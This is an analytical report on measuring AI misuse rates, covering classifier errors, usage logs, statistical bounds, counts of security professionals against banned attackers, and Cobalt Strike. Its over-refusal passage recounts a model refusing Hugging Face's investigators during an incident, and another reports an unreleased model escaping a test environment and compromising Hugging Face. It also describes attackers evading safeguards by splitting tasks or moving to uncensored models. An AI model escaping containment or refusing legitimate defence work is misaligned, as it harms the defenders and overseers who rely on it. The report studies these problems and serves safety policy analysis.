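The staff also used Clio to check their existing safety classifiers. A model scored each conversation in a random sample from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, and the staff compared each group's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés, programming questions that touched on security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They had flagged only 31% of conversations in a group that Clio labelled as unconstrained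 role-play with sensitive themes. Tamkin and colleagues treated the model's scores as the truth for this comparison, so they could find cases where the model and the classifiers disagreed but not mistakes that both made.

### Sorting ChatGPT messages by topic

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) used categories chosen in advance instead of letting groups emerge from the data. The sample contained about 1.1 million conversations, or 1.5 million according to OpenAI, whose economists carried out the study with David Deming of Harvard. A language model assigned each sampled message to one of 24 topics. The model was also given earlier messages, because a single message often makes little sense alone, but no more than ten, because some users keep one endless conversation about everything. The AI Institute at Harvard Business School notes that no member of the research team saw what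 users had written.

The topics describe the kind of help a user wanted, not whether it was harmful. A request to write an exploit would presumably count as computer programming, which made up 4.2% of messages and also includes ordinary requests for help with spreadsheets and websites. The study can therefore help estimate the total number of programming requests, but not how many were harmful. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post about the study, reports more than 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025, which implies roughly 750 million programming messages a week.

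The researchers linked message categories to some users' occupations inside a secure system that withheld results for small groups. A company could do the same to help estimate legitimate demand, by measuring what share of the people asking about viruses work in biology. Withholding results for small groups would be a problem here too, since there are few virologists and presumably far fewer attackers.

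### Public logs and outside researchers

Anyone can download and relabel a public log. To build the largest of these, *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to OpenAI's models, without an account, to people who agreed to let them publish their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they collected more than a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. They ran two automated detectors of toxic content on users' messages. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of the messages, and OpenAI's Moderation tool flagged 6.05%. Both flagged the same 3.73%, and at least one flagged 10.46%.

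The overlap between the two detectors can be used to estimate how many toxic messages both missed. OpenAI's tool flagged 46% of the messages that Detoxify flagged. If it also catches 46% of all toxic messages, then the 6.05% of messages it flagged implies a true rate of about 13%, and nearly 3% of messages were toxic but flagged by neither detector. This assumes that the flags are correct and that the detectors' misses are unrelated. Zhao and colleagues read some of the messages that only one detector flagged and found that most were toxic. The second assumption is shakier because both detectors probably miss subtle messages, in which case the true rate is higher than 13%.

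These figures don't measure how often people misuse hazardous capabilities. According to OpenAI's tool, 88.5% of the toxic user messages were sexual. The detectors' other categories cover content such as insults, threats, hatred and violence, and neither detector has a category for cyberattacks or pathogens. The rate of toxic messages also depends heavily on who uses a service. OpenAI's tool flagged 3.08% of messages in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another log of real users, and only 0.16% in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people chose to share. WildChat's rate was nearly forty times ShareGPT's. Zhao and colleagues think their service's anonymity may have attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on a site that required registration.

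The more recent *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) shows how to count rare events in a company's private logs. It used models to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe problem, a distorted view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Anthropic estimates that between one and ten of every 10,000 conversations are severe cases, with higher rates for some subjects than for others. Although these harms are different from misuse, they are similarly hard to measure. The study mostly measured the potential for harm because a conversation seldom reveals what the user did afterwards, and the same is true of a conversation about malware.

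Researchers outside the companies have had little chance to check such results. In Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Anka Reuel, a computer scientist who co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform for analysing real conversations, says of the companies' usage reports, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each use its tools to analyse about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Its contracts let it review the results for, among other things, information that could help people break its usage policies. Anthropic also excluded business customers and everyone who uses its models through the API, which lets software send requests automatically. That limit is sensible for a study of how individuals use a chatbot, but a study of misuse would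 need to include the API.

### OpenAI's scam ratio

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) directly compares harmful and protective use, estimating that people use ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than they use it for scams. OpenAI did not explain how it made the estimate, what period the estimate covers or how uncertain it is. "Up to" suggests that three is the upper end of a range, but OpenAI did not give the lower end.

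The sources count scam detection in different units. OpenAI's newsletter *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, published a few days earlier, counts three people protecting themselves for every attempt by a scammer to misuse ChatGPT. Dreazen's *Event Recap* (2025) summarises a talk by the same OpenAI investigator and compares scam-detection interactions, rather than people, with attempts. A person might check one suspicious message or twenty, and an attempt might be one request or a month's work, so the two ratios could differ.

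Taken at face value, three to one means that a quarter of all scam-related use is criminal. According to the newsletter, scam checks account for about 15 million messages a month. If the ratio refers to messages, scammers sent at least 5 million. ChatGPT handled 18 billion messages a week, or about 78 billion a month, so the scammers' share was about 0.006%. People could therefore cite the same 5 million messages as 25% of scam-related use to argue for tighter controls, or as 0.006% of all use to argue against them.

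The ratio also depends on how well OpenAI recognises each kind of use. Someone checking for a scam usually says so, whereas scammers mostly ask for simple things, such as translations. OpenAI describes a scam centre in Myanmar that also used ChatGPT to draw up schedules and assign desks and dormitory beds. If OpenAI recognised only half of the scammers' use, the true ratio would be 1.5 to one. Counting all of a scam centre's use as criminal, as Foley and colleagues did with Bitcoin users, would lower the ratio further.

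Even an accurate ratio of legitimate to harmful requests would not show how harm compares with benefit, because one scammer can reach many people. OpenAI found that one group, probably in Cambodia, used its models to write text messages and then sent them in bulk to American phone numbers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating service that likely defrauded hundreds of victims a month, using a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and a single API customer. Its advertisements sent men to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and passed them on to the next stage of the scam. The estimate of victims is based mainly on what the scammers typed, which OpenAI could not verify.

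Suppose a scammer asks for one text message and sends it to 10,000 phones, and one recipient loses $1,000. If the scammer could have written a slightly worse message without the model, the model might be responsible for a tenth of that loss, or $100. Three people who ask the model to check suspicious messages, each with a 1 in 50 chance of avoiding a $1,000 loss, would together save $60 on average. The harm here exceeds the benefit even though protective requests outnumber criminal ones by three to one. With a romance scam, the benefit could exceed the harm, since a scammer might need hundreds of translated messages to defraud one person, and each would account for only a small part of the harm.

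OpenAI could settle some of this by publishing separate counts of accounts, requests and estimated victims. Its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) reports that another Cambodian network may have dealt with hundreds of targets, but it gives no new ratio and describes the full financial losses as unknown.

### How many requests someone would have to read

If a company reads *n* randomly chosen requests and finds nothing harmful, the misuse rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is *m*, the chance that all *n* requests are harmless is (1 − *m*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*nm*) when *m* is small. This chance is 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*, and lower when *m* is higher. The 95% upper bound on the misuse rate is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

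| Requests read, none harmful | 95% upper bound on the misuse rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 per million |
| 100,000 | 30 per million |
| 250,000 | 12 per million |
| 1,000,000 | 3 per million |
| 1,500,000 | 2 per million |

To show that misuse is below the break-even rate of 2 per million, the company would need about 1.5 million requests, all labelled correctly. Labelling them at one minute each would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. A single harmful request in the sample would raise the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the company would then need almost 2.4 million requests to show the same thing.

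These numbers apply to whichever group of queries the company is measuring. To measure the misuse rate among questions about pathogens, it needs 1.5 million of those questions. Wybitul estimates that 0.85% of queries concern pathogens, so the company would have to search about 176 million queries to find them.

The rule also assumes that requests are independent, but requests from one person tend to resemble each other. WildChat's million conversations came from about 205,000 IP addresses. If a reviewer read every conversation and found no one with harmful aims, the upper bound would be 3 per million conversations but about 15 per million users, treating each address as one user. A company that wants to estimate the number of attackers should sample accounts and read enough of each account's history to judge it.

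### Correcting for labelling mistakes

No company would have people read 1.5 million requests, so a model would have to do most of the labelling. At the 2024 price of a Clio run, processing 1.5 million conversations would cost about $730. The difficulty is that false positives outnumber harmful requests when misuse is rare.

If 0.01% of requests are harmful, a million requests include 100 harmful ones. A labeller that catches every harmful request and wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent ones would flag those 100 along with about 1,000 innocent requests. The measured misuse rate would be 0.11%, eleven times the true rate. If no requests were harmful, the measured rate would still be 0.1%.

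Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Their standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, is named after the two researchers who published it in 1978:

True rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

The numerator removes the flags that innocent requests would produce, and the denominator adjusts for harmful requests that the labeller missed. In the example, (0.11% − 0.1%) / (100% − 0.1%) gives 0.01%, the correct answer. But the company has to know the false positive rate, and a small error in it changes the result completely. With the same measured rate of 0.11%, different assumptions produce these results:

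| Assumed false positive rate | Corrected misuse rate |
|---|---|
| 0.08% | 0.03% |
| 0.09% | 0.02% |
| 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 0.11% | 0 |
| 0.12% | −0.01% |

A misuse rate can't be negative, so analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero. The zero hides how uncertain the estimate is, because the data in such cases are compatible both with no misuse and with several times the true amount.

To estimate a misuse rate of 0.01% to within half its value, the company would have to know the false positive rate to within 0.005 percentage points. This would take a test on about 1.5 million requests that it already knew to be innocent, so the correction saves very little work. Actual tests are far smaller. Thoughtful Technologist says that Chatterji and colleagues checked their labels on 149 public conversations from WildChat. That may be enough for topics that make up 10% of messages, but it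 is far too small a test for rare misuse. By the rule of three, a labeller that made no mistakes on 149 innocent conversations could still have a false positive rate of 2%, 200 times the misuse rate in the example.

The false positive rate also varies with the subject. Anthropic's classifiers sometimes wrongly flagged résumés and questions about network programming, so a hiring season or the launch of a popular coding tool could raise the number of false flags without any change in misuse. Analysts who corrected the count using last year's requests would then wrongly conclude that misuse had risen. Estimating the error rates separately for each subject would help, though each estimate would need its own large test. The detection rate is even harder to measure, because a test set contains only harmful requests that someone has already recognised.

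A simpler approach is to have people read the requests the labeller flags. In the example there are 1,100, which a small team could read in a few days. If the reviewers can tell which are harmful, they will find the 100, and the company can report a misuse rate of at least 100 per million. It still won't know how many harmful requests the labeller missed. To show that these are rarer than 2 per million, reviewers would have to read about 1.5 million requests that the labeller had passed as innocent. Proving that some misuse exists therefore takes much less reading than proving that there is very little, but a company needs to prove the latter to justify opening up a capability with catastrophic potential.

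### Harmful intentions that reviewers cannot see

All of this assumes that a careful reader could label a request correctly from its text, which is often impossible. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot definitively determine a user's intentions. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) likewise reports that a "meaningful share" of threat activity falls in a grey zone. Requests to translate a text, modify code or create a website, for example, could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. Even the accounts OpenAI banned for hacking mostly made innocuous-looking requests.

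The resulting error can go in either direction. A novelist's question about poison may get a harmful label, while a fraudster's request for a translation almost certainly gets a harmless one. The Rogan–Gladen correction cannot fix this, because it needs some requests whose true purpose is known. OpenAI says it looks for patterns in an account's behaviour instead of judging requests in isolation. Those patterns are more likely to reveal a scam centre that leaves many traces than one careful person who asks a few questions.

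If someone splits a harmful project into ordinary requests, a count of harmful requests would miss all of it, and grouping similar conversations may not help. Clio found the search-engine network because the network's accounts were all asking for nearly the same thing. A project made up of different tasks would be spread across different groups. Some of its requests would also be missing from the company's logs if the person used other companies' models too, and OpenAI reports that malicious users increasingly combine models this way.

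Safeguards also change the logs, because people who expect a refusal may not ask or may hide their purpose. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had later gone ahead without its help. This user's logs would contain a refused request and some routine editing. A company that counts only openly harmful requests could see its misuse rate fall after it tightens its rules, even if the number of people with harmful aims stays the same.

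### Demand that moves to uncensored models

Some of these people use models that have no safeguards. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computer, where no company keeps a log. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how many models without safeguards exist and what people build with them. They looked at Hugging Face, a large website for sharing models, which then hosted too many models to test one by one.

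Lin and colleagues started from 1,218 models they had labelled as uncensored, along with datasets they knew to be censored or uncensored. They then mapped how 17,104 models descended from one another and which data their makers had trained them on. A machine-learning system used this map to label the rest, on the principle that a model made by training an uncensored model on toxic text is probably uncensored too. It identified 11,598 uncensored models. The researchers tested a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored. By the rule of three, up to about 3.6% of the labels could be wrong, which would hardly affect the total.

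The number of downloads is a much weaker measure of criminal demand. At least 25 of the models had more than a million downloads each, and Mistral-7B-v0.1 had more than 19 million. It is a general-purpose base model that counts as uncensored because it has no built-in moderation. Developers build all sorts of products on base models, so most of its downloads probably had nothing to do with crime. One user can also download a model many times, or download it once and run it for thousands of people.

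The applications are closer to actual use. Lin and colleagues found 52 websites and 229 projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that ran on uncensored models, as well as 32 listings in three underground forums. The forum listings mostly concerned erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Lin and colleagues count sexual role-play and storytelling among the cybercriminal activities they study. Some of it involved children, but some would be lawful entertainment for adults, so the number of applications is not a count of criminal services. The findings do show that people were seeking malicious code and hacking help in places where OpenAI and Anthropic would never see their requests, though nobody knows how many requests they made.

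A provider's own misuse rate can therefore be much lower than the rate among everyone who wants a capability. Suppose 100,000 honest people and 1,000 criminals want help with some technique, and safeguards lead 900 of the criminals to use uncensored models instead. The provider then has 100 criminals among its 100,100 users, or 0.1%, while the rate among everyone is about 1%. The 0.1% figure is right for deciding how many reviewers to hire this month, but not for deciding whether to remove the safeguards, because removing them might bring some of the 900 back.

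How much harm these users would do depends on why they came back. If uncensored models already did everything they needed, the provider's model would give them no uplift, so their return would raise the misuse rate without raising expected harm. If they came back because the provider's model could do something uncensored models could not, each of their requests would carry more expected harm than the requests in the current logs.

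## Counting the people who need offensive security skills

A second way to estimate the legitimate share is to count the people who have a professional reason to ask for a capability and compare that number with the number likely to misuse it. This avoids guessing intentions from the text of requests, and the count can include people whose requests never reach a monitored service. The method suits capabilities tied to a particular occupation. Offensive security, the practice of attacking computer systems to find their weaknesses, is a good test because governments and industry bodies publish figures on the workforce.

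### Why defenders attack systems

Companies hire penetration testers to find out whether criminals could get into their networks. O*NET's *Penetration Testers*, an entry in the US government's database of occupations, describes the job as simulating attacks with the tools and techniques of real adversaries. Penetration testers look for flaws, try to get in, and report what worked. Red teams do something similar over a longer period, often imitating a particular criminal group and keeping the exercise secret from most of the staff to see whether anyone notices.

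Much of this work requires exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw. A scanning program may list hundreds of possible flaws in a network, and testers use working exploits to find out which ones an attacker could use. Once inside, they practise lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Companies also pay outsiders to report flaws, through programs called bug bounties. Other analysts take apart exploits that criminals are already using, to learn which systems are at risk and write rules for detecting the attack.

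All of these people might ask a chatbot for the same things a criminal would. They also ask for many other things, since a penetration tester's tasks, as listed by O*NET, include writing audit reports, updating company policies and checking whether servers could overheat.

### From all security staff to exploit writers

The largest count comes from ISC2, an association that certifies security professionals. Its *Global Cybersecurity Workforce Prepares for an AI-Driven World* (2024) puts the world's cybersecurity workforce at 5,468,173 people, which is far more precise than the method allows. ISC2 estimated the American workforce from its own survey, official counts of businesses, adjusted government statistics and past trends. It then used the American figure as a baseline for other countries, most of which had no reliable figures of their own. The count leaves out China and India.

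Many of the 5.5 million people work on security only part of the time. Of ISC2's 15,852 respondents, 19% spent their whole working week on it, and about a third spent less than half. Counting each person at the midpoint of their survey band makes the 5.5 million equivalent to about 3.4 million full-time staff.

Very few of them attack systems for a living. Asked for the focus of their role, 2% of respondents chose security testing. Another 10% worked in areas where they would sometimes need to understand or reproduce an attack: vulnerability management, threat intelligence, incident response and digital forensics. Applied to the whole workforce, these shares give the following numbers:

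| Group | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| All security staff | 100% | 5,470,000 |
| Testing and the four related areas | 12% | 656,000 |
| Security testing | 2% | 109,000 |
| Testers who write their own exploits | 0.4% (assumed) | 22,000 |

The last row is based on the assumption that one tester in five writes exploits and the rest use other people's tools. The 109,000 figure is also rough, because rounding alone could put it anywhere from 82,000 to 137,000. The respondents may not be representative of the workforce either, since 46% were in the United States and only 3% were junior staff. The next survey, ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), lists 24 job roles among its 16,029 respondents, but penetration tester is not one of them.

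Official statistics are more careful but don't separately count the people who need offensive security skills. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts* gives 192,900 analyst jobs in the United States in 2025. American statisticians put penetration testers in a different category, "Computer Occupations, All Other", which had 472,000 workers in 2024, most of whom were not penetration testers.

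The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* estimates a security workforce of 143,000, while the official population survey finds only 69,900 security professionals. The report attributes the gap largely to security staff whom the survey classifies as programmers or consultants. Its own estimate starts with the previous year's figure, adds people who entered the field and subtracts those who left. The researchers could account for 9,100 entrants and added another 2,600, supposedly from related professions, to match the rise in the population survey.

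The British figures allow a rough check on ISC2's 2%. Two percent of 143,000 is about 2,900 testers. The government report found that 32% of security firms had staff in security testing, and the UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* gives the previous year's number of firms as 2,165, so about 690 firms had such staff. If all the testers worked at those firms, each would have about four on average. This is possible in an industry where the median firm has three or four people in security roles and a few firms have many more.

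ISC2, an industry body that sells certifications, has a reason to prefer large numbers. In 2024 it estimated that the world was short of 4.76 million security workers, or 87% of the existing workforce. The British government estimated that Britain was short of 3,800, or less than 3%. Most of the difference comes from how they defined a shortage. ISC2 counted the staff that organisations said they needed, whether or not they had the money to hire them, while the British researchers counted the yearly shortfall in people entering the labour market.

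ISC2 dropped its shortage estimate in 2025 because respondents had come to see a lack of skills as a more pressing problem than a lack of people. SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, but SANS sells training, so it benefits from a skills shortage as much as from a staff shortage. None of this makes the headcounts false, but an AI company that wants to show how many honest customers it would inconvenience should not start with the 5.5 million figure.

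Certificates and bug-bounty registrations could fill some of the gaps, since they include students and hobbyists whom a workforce survey misses, but they can easily lead to overcounting. ISC2 advertises nearly 675,000 "members, candidates and associates", but candidates have not yet earned a certificate. Bounty platform registrations include people who signed up but never reported a flaw. Adding all the lists together would count a tester with a job, two certificates and accounts on two platforms five times. It would be better to start with the number of people in security jobs and add only the bounty hunters who have no such job and have had a report accepted in the past year.

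Even a perfect count of professionals would miss some legitimate demand. The British researchers found that 30% of businesses lacked advanced skills such as penetration testing. A shop owner who can't afford a tester may ask a model to check the shop's website, and as models improve, such people could far outnumber testers. Most would need only routine checks, so they add more to the demand for basic help than for new exploits.

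### The attackers Anthropic banned

Workforce surveys don't cover attackers, so any count of them has to start with those who have been caught. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators identified the accounts. The study includes only accounts that Anthropic knew enough about to match their activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, so it leaves out others banned in the same period.

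Most of these users wanted help preparing attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used Claude to develop malware, and 64.7% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, and they averaged 56.4 on Anthropic's 100-point risk scale, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

The scale adds up points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Because it adds the points instead of multiplying them, a zero on one part doesn't cancel out high scores on the others. Guru and colleagues give the example of a novice who accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit, which they want their detection systems to flag even though the user meant no harm. The scores therefore measure how worrying an account's activity was, not how likely an attack was to succeed.

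The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are moving towards more dangerous uses of AI, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. A higher share also doesn't necessarily mean there were more such accounts. If 600 of the accounts had come from the first half of the year and 232 from the second, the number at medium risk or higher would have fallen from about 200 to 130.

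These percentages also aren't misuse rates, because they only cover accounts banned for misuse. Calculating a misuse rate would require the number of legitimate accounts that asked for the same kinds of help. If there were 50,000 legitimate accounts, the 832 banned accounts would make up 1.6% of the total. If there were 5 million, they would make up 0.02%.

The 832 is also a poor count of attackers. It leaves out attackers Anthropic didn't detect, those it banned without learning much about them, and those who used other models. One person may also have opened several accounts. The selection probably affects the percentages too, since someone who used Claude throughout an attack would leave more evidence than someone who asked for one script.

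The most dangerous case in the data would be hard to recognise from a list of techniques. In a state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers connected Claude to open-source penetration testing tools and had it carry out much of the work with little human involvement. They compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. They used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. Skill also made little difference to the number of techniques. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20.

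### Licensed and cracked copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating attacks, makes it possible to observe both legitimate and criminal users in the field. A user runs a "team server", which sends instructions to a small program called Beacon on each compromised machine. Red teams buy the tool from the software company Fortra. Criminals use unauthorised copies, which began to appear after someone cracked the downloadable trial version, according to Recorded Future's *Identifying Cobalt Strike Servers*. The National Crime Agency, which leads British work against organised crime, says that the tools, training guides and videos that come with the legal version let criminals use it with little skill or money.

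Investigators look for Cobalt Strike team servers by scanning the internet for telltale features, such as the software's default security certificate. In a survey of these servers, Cobalt Strike's developers requested a copy of Beacon from each one and examined its settings and code to find out the version, whether the copy was trial or licensed, and whether someone had altered it.

One useful setting is the watermark, a number that the licence server issues. NCC Group's *Mining data from Cobalt Strike beacons* explains that versions since December 2017 include it and that it should be unique to each installation, though people who crack the software usually patch it. If the same number appears on apparently unconnected servers, somebody has probably copied a licence.

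This evidence can be ambiguous. *Rare Watermark Links Cobalt Strike 4.10 Team Servers to Ongoing Suspicious Activity*, by researchers at the security company Hunt, describes a group of servers with a watermark that they found at only five other internet addresses. The servers' domain names imitated well-known brands, which suggested phishing, but red teams also register lookalike domains to test whether employees will fall for fake emails.

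The servers ran a version from July 2024, so any criminals operating them had obtained recent software despite Fortra's controls. Cobalt Strike's *License Authorization Files* says that the program won't start without a valid authorisation file and that, since version 4.9, each file works for only one version.

In March 2023 a US court allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that health organisations use to share information about threats, to disrupt the infrastructure behind cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, Fortra's security-testing tool. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) linked ransomware associated with those copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. In June 2024 the UK's National Crime Agency and its partners acted against 690 malicious instances of the software at 129 internet providers, and 593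 were offline by the end of the week.

Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike*, a 2025 update on a nearly two-year-old campaign, reports that the number of unauthorised copies seen in the wild had fallen by 80%. The campaign's partners had seized more than 200 malicious domains. The average time between detecting a copy and taking it down was less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

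The 80% covers only copies that investigators could see, which is a larger difficulty than Fortra's obvious interest in showing that it has the problem under control. Scans can miss a server that responds only to certain addresses, runs for a few days, or uses a different certificate from the default. Criminals may also have switched to other tools, much as darknet customers switched from Bitcoin to Monero. Scans miss legitimate use too, because a careful red team hides its server for the same reasons a criminal does, and a server inside a client's private network is invisible from outside. A criminal who obtained a genuine licence by fraud would look like a legitimate customer.

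Calculating a misuse rate from the scans would also require the number of legitimate servers. If, for illustration, investigators could see 3,000 of them alongside the 690 malicious ones, the malicious share would have been 19% before the June 2024 operation and 3% after it, even with no change in legitimate use. A tool's misuse rate therefore depends partly on how much enforcement there has been against its misuse.

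The scans also count servers, and one server can control many machines. According to Microsoft, hackers tried to infect about 1.5 million devices over two years using cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. In 2021, criminals used one such copy to attack Ireland's health service and took over more than 80% of its IT system. Even if 97% of Cobalt Strike servers belonged to honest testers, the other 3% could do enough damage to justify the takedowns.

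### A range for the legitimate share

The counts of professionals and banned accounts can produce a range for the legitimate share of people who want AI help with offensive security. It rests on these assumptions:

- Everyone in the chosen professional group wants such help.
- Bounty hunters without security jobs, students, small business owners, and professionals in China and India add nothing to the legitimate side.
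- Each of the 832 accounts represents one attacker.
- The true number of attackers who want such help is one, ten or a hundred times 832.

The second assumption lowers the legitimate share. The last is a guess, because the data contain nothing that would fix the multiplier.

| Legitimate users | 832 attackers | 8,320 attackers | 83,200 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22,000 exploit writers | 96% | 73% | 21% |
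| 109,000 testers | 99.2% | 93% | 57% |
| 656,000 in testing and related areas | 99.9% | 99% | 89% |

The results run from 21% to 99.9%, but the extremes are hard to defend. The 99.9% comes from counting the accounts that Anthropic selected for one study as all the attackers in the world. The 21% comes from comparing a very narrow group of professionals with everyone who wants help with any kind of attack, including people who just want a phishing page. The comparison should be between professionals and attackers who want the same kind of help. If 6.5% of the 83,200 attackers want help with lateral movement, as in Anthropic's data, that is about 5,400 attackers. With 109,000 testers, the legitimate share is then 95%, even with the highest multiplier.

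For offensive help in general, the middle estimate of 93% is a reasonable working figure. It would fall if professionals were slow to adopt AI. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 28% of respondents said they had integrated AI tools into their security operations. If only 28% of the testers used AI for this work and all 8,320 attackers did, the legitimate share would be 79%.

If 93% of users are legitimate, there are about 13 of them for each attacker. If all users send the same number of requests, answering does more good than harm as long as the expected harm from a malicious request is less than 13 times the benefit of a legitimate one. The harm is probably below that threshold for a question about how to scan a network, since free tools already do it, but it may well be above it for a working exploit against software that many hospitals use and few have updated.

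Attackers may not send the same number of requests, however. Suppose that a person working by hand sends 100 requests a month and a person who automates the work sends 5,000. With 109,000 testers and 8,320 attackers, the results are:

| Who automates | Legitimate requests | Malicious requests | Legitimate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10.9 million | 0.8 million | 93% |
| One attacker in ten | 10.9 million | 4.9 million | 69% |
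| All attackers | 10.9 million | 41.6 million | 21% |
| All attackers and one tester in ten | 64.3 million | 41.6 million | 61% |
| Everybody | 545 million | 41.6 million | 93% |

With the same number of people on each side, the legitimate share can therefore be 21% or 93%, depending on who automates first. Attackers can automate, as 80% of the accounts in Anthropic's study misused Claude Code, a tool that lets the model run commands and carry out long tasks. Testers can use it too, but they need a client's permission for each system they attack, which limits how far they can scale up.

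If a fiftyfold rise in malicious requests cut the legitimate share from 93% to 21%, expected harm would not necessarily have risen fiftyfold too. Five thousand malicious requests might all belong to one break-in that would previously have taken 100 requests and more of the attacker's own time, or they might be attempts on 50 different victims. To estimate the harm, a company would have to group requests into attacks and count the attacks.

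### When a model refuses a defender

All of these calculations give every legitimate request the same value. In *The safety penalty* (August 2026), David Bianco of Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, argues that refusals are especially harmful during an attack. He uses the title phrase for the time defenders lose when a model refuses to unscramble malware or explain an exploit and they have to do the work by hand.

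The main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model got out of a test environment and compromised Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual cloud-based model, which refused. It then lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open model with fewer restrictions. Bianco notes that Hugging Face's business is hosting open models and that most organisations could not have switched so quickly. In Bianco's view, attackers avoid this delay because they can either choose a model that doesn't refuse or remove the safety training from one that does.

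The standard reply is that attackers would gain from the same help. *Navigating Dual-Use*, which the AI security company Irregular published before the Talos complaint, accepts that refusals can weaken defence. But it warns that unrestricted access could help malicious actors develop more sophisticated attacks and let people without expertise do more damage.

Which side is right depends mostly on whether the restricted models give attackers any uplift over open ones. Bianco says open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, and Hugging Face finished its analysis with one, which supports this, at least for forensic work. But the remaining gap could still give attackers some uplift, and Bianco also says the newest restricted models have sharper cyber capabilities. Anthropic's 832 accounts are some evidence that attackers see a difference, because their users risked losing their accounts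 by using Claude when they could have used uncensored models. Convenience may explain part of that, and open models have improved since the study began in March 2025.

The two positions are closer on what to do. Bianco wants security teams to track how often models refuse them and to have a fallback ready. Irregular wants AI companies to have options besides allowing or refusing a request. A company can allow the request but monitor the user, or require verification first, such as a phone number or a full identity check. It can also monitor users whose requests it refuses.

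Irregular proposes four criteria for choosing between these responses. The first is how strongly the request points to harm. For instance, code that encrypts large parts of a file system in a non-standard way is more likely to be ransomware than a privacy tool. The second is technical complexity. Basic techniques are useful to many people and easy to find elsewhere, but few people need expert techniques, and most of those who do work for known organisations that could pass a check. The third is the user's history. A new account that immediately asks for advanced exploits deserves more caution than one with a long record of defensive research. The fourth is timing. A company might refuse to write an exploit for a flaw that became public yesterday but agree to write one for an old flaw that most systems have patched.

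If there are about 109,000 security testers in the world, or even several times as many, checking who they are is manageable. Independent bug bounty hunters and small firms would have more trouble proving who they are than employees of a large security company.

The timing criterion is harder to reconcile with Bianco's complaint. An exploit is most useful to criminals in the days after a flaw becomes public, which is also when defenders most need to test their own systems and check whether someone has already broken in. Both groups make requests that look the same, so a rule based on timing would have to exempt users whom the AI developer has already checked. Anthropic now sends some dual-use security work through such a verification programme. A company that applies only after it discovers a break-in will still lose time waiting for approval.

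## Counting vaccine and virus researchers against would-be attackers

Comparing professionals with attackers is harder in biology than in computer security. Biological attackers are so rare that a few more or fewer would change the misuse rate, and some of the most worrying users are professionals themselves.

Vaccine researchers have legitimate reasons to ask alarming questions. A live vaccine contains a weakened form of the virus it protects against. To make one, researchers have to grow the virus, find out what lets it cause disease, change that part, and check that the weakened form doesn't become dangerous again. Someone who wanted a more harmful virus could use much of the same knowledge.

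Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. The applicant wanted to identify viral genes that disable part of the body's immune response, and to confirm that a virus without one of them was less harmful to mice. Anthropic points out that the results would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen such a gene's effect.

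### Several counts of the legitimate community

The narrowest count of researchers is based on doctorates. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt's estimate that American universities award 125 doctorates in virology a year and at least four times as many in related fields that teach similar skills. Esvelt counts about 20 years of graduates, which gives 2,500 virologists and at least 10,000 people with similar skills. Righetti multiplies similar American numbers by about 3.5 to estimate world totals, which here would give roughly 9,000 virologists and 35,000 people with similar skills.

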